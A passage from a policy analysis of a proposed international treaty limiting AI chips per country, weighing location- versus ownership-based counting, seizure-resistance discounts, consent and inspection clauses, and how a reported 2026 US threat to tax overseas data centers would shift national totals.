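The same problem arises, less visibly, with countries and companies outside the agreement. A treaty that counted only by location would miss chips that American companies put in a non-member country, and one that counted only by ownership would miss chips in a member country that belong to a company from outside. Either rule needs a catch-all provision that counts an otherwise uncounted chip toward any member linked to it by territory or ownership.

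The discount has a different weakness in that it rewards paperwork. In the example, each ten percentage points of discount frees 40,000 chips of allowance for the host. CSIS puts the cost of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each, so ten points let the host buy another $1 billion of chips. A government with that much at stake will hire good lawyers to argue that a new statute or contract clause has made seizure impossible.

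The AI Diffusion Rule similarly rewarded countries by letting them double their caps in return for a signed assurance, although American officials had to judge whether the assurance was adequate. Trusted companies had to meet 19 certification and policy requirements in areas such as transit security, staff vetting and protection of model weights. These are real safeguards against smugglers and hackers, but few of them would help if the host state's soldiers controlled the building.

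The agency should base the discount on a test of what people can do with the machines. Inspectors could cut the site's foreign connections without warning, give a team of engineers physical access for two weeks, and count how many chips they got working. The engineers would have to come from other countries, because the host gets a larger discount if the chips look hard to use, which gives its own engineers an incentive to fail. Owners might object to letting strangers practice breaking into their hardware.

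The pledge depends heavily on what counts as the owner's consent. A host that had put the owner's local subsidiary under forced administration could have its own appointee consent to everything. The text should therefore require written consent from the ultimate parent, given outside the host's territory. Even this could fail if the host held the parent's executives in custody or threatened the company's other business there.

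False alarms are also possible. A company in a dispute over electricity prices could report a power cut as a seizure and set off penalties against the host. The model clause therefore requires inspectors to confirm the breach before penalties apply. A host could delay the penalties by keeping inspectors out, so the clause treats refusal of entry as confirmation.

### How a home state could shift the totals

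President Trump's November 2026 threat to tax American companies that build data centers abroad shows how a home state could change these totals. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump also said his administration would not allow a proposed data center in Finland, but said at the same event that companies could still build abroad if they paid. He argued that China would otherwise take all the data centers.

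As of early December, no bill, executive order or regulation is known to have followed Trump's threat. He gave no rate, start date or list of companies, and said he had not yet told his officials, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). A new federal tax would normally have to pass Congress, which Democrats won control of in the November midterms. The administration could instead get a similar effect by refusing export licenses for American sites abroad.

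If such a tax had led American companies to install half of the 400,000 chips at home, the host's location-based total would have been 300,000 instead of 500,000, and the American total 15.2 million instead of 15 million. Under ownership-based counting, neither total would have changed. A decision in Washington can therefore bring a host within its limit, or remove two fifths of the computing on its territory, without the host doing anything.

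Companies might instead avoid the tax by renting chips from a local firm that buys them and builds the site. The location-based totals would stay at 500,000 and 15 million, but the ownership-based totals would change to match them, since all 400,000 chips would now belong to the host's own companies. It is unclear from Trump's remarks whether renting would count as building. Companies also have a practical reason to keep sites abroad whatever the tax. As The Express Tribune points out, they often need to be close to their users to avoid delays in tasks such as payment processing.

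A location-based treaty would encourage Washington to place chips abroad, because each American-owned chip in Finland or Abu Dhabi would leave room for another under the limit on chips in the United States. A government that now threatens to tax foreign sites might start to subsidize them. If the parties based each country's limit on its total on a single date, they would also lock in the effects of that year's policies. A host that lost an American project to the tax just before that date would start with a lower limit, even if Congress repealed the tax a year later. Using an average over several years would reduce the damage, as would letting two countries transfer allowance between them when a large project moves.
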